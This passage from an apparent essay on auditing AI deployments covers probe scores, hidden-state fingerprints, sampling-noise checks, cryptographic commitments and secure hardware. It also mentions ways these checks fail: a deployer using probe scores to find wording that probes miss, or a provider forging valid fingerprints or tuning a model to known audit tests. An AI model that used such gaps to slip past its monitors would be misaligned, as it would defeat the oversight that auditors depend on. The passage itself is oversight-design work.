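The provider could apply a set of probes to each agent run and log only the scores. The scores take up little space and reveal much less about the users or the model than hidden states do. Providers already run probes on live traffic, so they would mainly need to keep and share the scores.

An auditor can learn little from a probe score of 0.8 without knowing how often the probe is wrong on similar text. The provider would have to publish test results for each probe or let the auditor test it. A deployer who received the scores could also use them to find wording that a probe misses.

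**Hidden-state summaries.** A provider can record a short summary of the hidden states, and an auditor who has the model's weights can later rerun the computation and compare the results. *TOPLOC* (2025) stores 128 large values from the final hidden states for every 32 tokens, encoded in 8 bytes per token. That is about a thousandth of the size of the full final hidden states. Unlike the signed manifests for cache relays, this method tolerates small rounding differences.

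Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC misses subtle changes, such as a provider rounding the model's weights. Their own fingerprint detected rounding to 4 bits almost perfectly from just two output tokens. They also developed a check that needs no fingerprint. Many servers choose a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. If the auditor knows the random seed, it can reproduce the noise. For a recorded token $t^*$ and the token $\hat t$ that the auditor's copy of the model would have chosen, the check computes

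$$\delta=(\ell_{\hat t}+T g_{\hat t})-(\ell_{t^*}+T g_{t^*}),$$

where $\ell$ is a token's score, $g$ is its noise, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls the amount of randomness. If both choose the same token, $\delta$ is zero. If the totals are 12.31 for the auditor's choice and 12.30 for the recorded token, the gap of 0.01 could easily come from rounding. A gap of 4 would suggest a different model or setting. This check detected 4-bit rounding within 300 tokens, and the provider had to store nothing beyond the tokens, the seed and the settings.

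Unlike this check, fingerprints of hidden states show only that the text and the hidden states are consistent with each other. A dishonest provider could write any text it liked, run it through the model, and record a valid fingerprint.

A fingerprint might also reveal the fault that Zhang and Yang studied, in which deleted text survives in the cache. The original hidden states would reflect the deleted text, but those from a replay of the remaining transcript would not, so the two fingerprints should differ. Karvonen and colleagues tested for rounded weights, sampling errors and simulated bugs, so this use would need separate testing.

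An auditor could ask the provider to replay a run, apply a probe or repeat a "spider"-to-"ant" experiment, and return only the result. The auditor would then have to trust that the provider had used the right model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains the standard remedy, a cryptographic commitment, in which the provider publishes a code computed from the model. The code reveals nothing about the weights, but the provider can't later pass off a different model as the one it committed to.

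In the certification process that the paper describes, the provider sees the audit data before it commits to a model, so it could first adjust the model to those tests. For a query about hidden states, the provider should therefore commit to a model before it learns which probe the auditor will use.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) adds random checks. The provider commits to a model in advance and sends each answer with a commitment to a log, which takes up about 1 kB per token. Auditors pose as ordinary users, so the provider can't tell beforehand which requests they will check. After receiving an answer, they identify themselves, and the provider must prove that it ran the computation properly. It may delete the log after a set period if nobody asks for an audit. A log for a 100,000-token run would take up about 100 MB, slightly more than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's main cache.

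Proving every step would be far too slow for routine use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 986 seconds to commit to a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and 803 seconds to prove it. At that rate, 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days to commit to and over 18 days to prove. Lighter schemes give up some of the guarantees of a full proof. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports adding 0.97% to the time of a 512-token run for the provider and 0.12% for the verifier, with 880 bytes of commitment data.

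Auditors could work on the provider's premises or on secure hardware. With the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe, they could use their own tools on the provider's machines, and the provider could check what they took away. They could follow up unexpected results, which is difficult when every query goes through the provider's staff. But the provider could see their questions and might control which runs and tools were available.

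Secure hardware could reduce that dependence. Some processors can run a program in protected memory and sign a statement identifying the program. An auditor could use such a statement to confirm that the agreed probe ran on the agreed model, without seeing the weights. The auditor would still have to show that the probe measured the right property.

### Storing internal state and querying it

Cost and privacy are good reasons not to store the internal state of every run, but much weaker reasons not to replay a single run under investigation, since a replay takes seconds and need not leave a lasting copy. Cost is also becoming a weaker reason not to store internal state for models with small caches.

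Secrecy is a reason not to give auditors large numbers of hidden states or a copy of the weights, but it doesn't justify refusing to run a probe and report its score. Current tools are unreliable, which should limit what an auditor concludes from a query, but this would justify refusing the query only if its answer were the sole evidence for a serious decision. An auditor can query a past run only if the deployer and the provider have kept enough to replay it. For a closed model, that means at least the exact tokens, the version of the weights, and a record of any cache the server reused, compressed or failed to clear.
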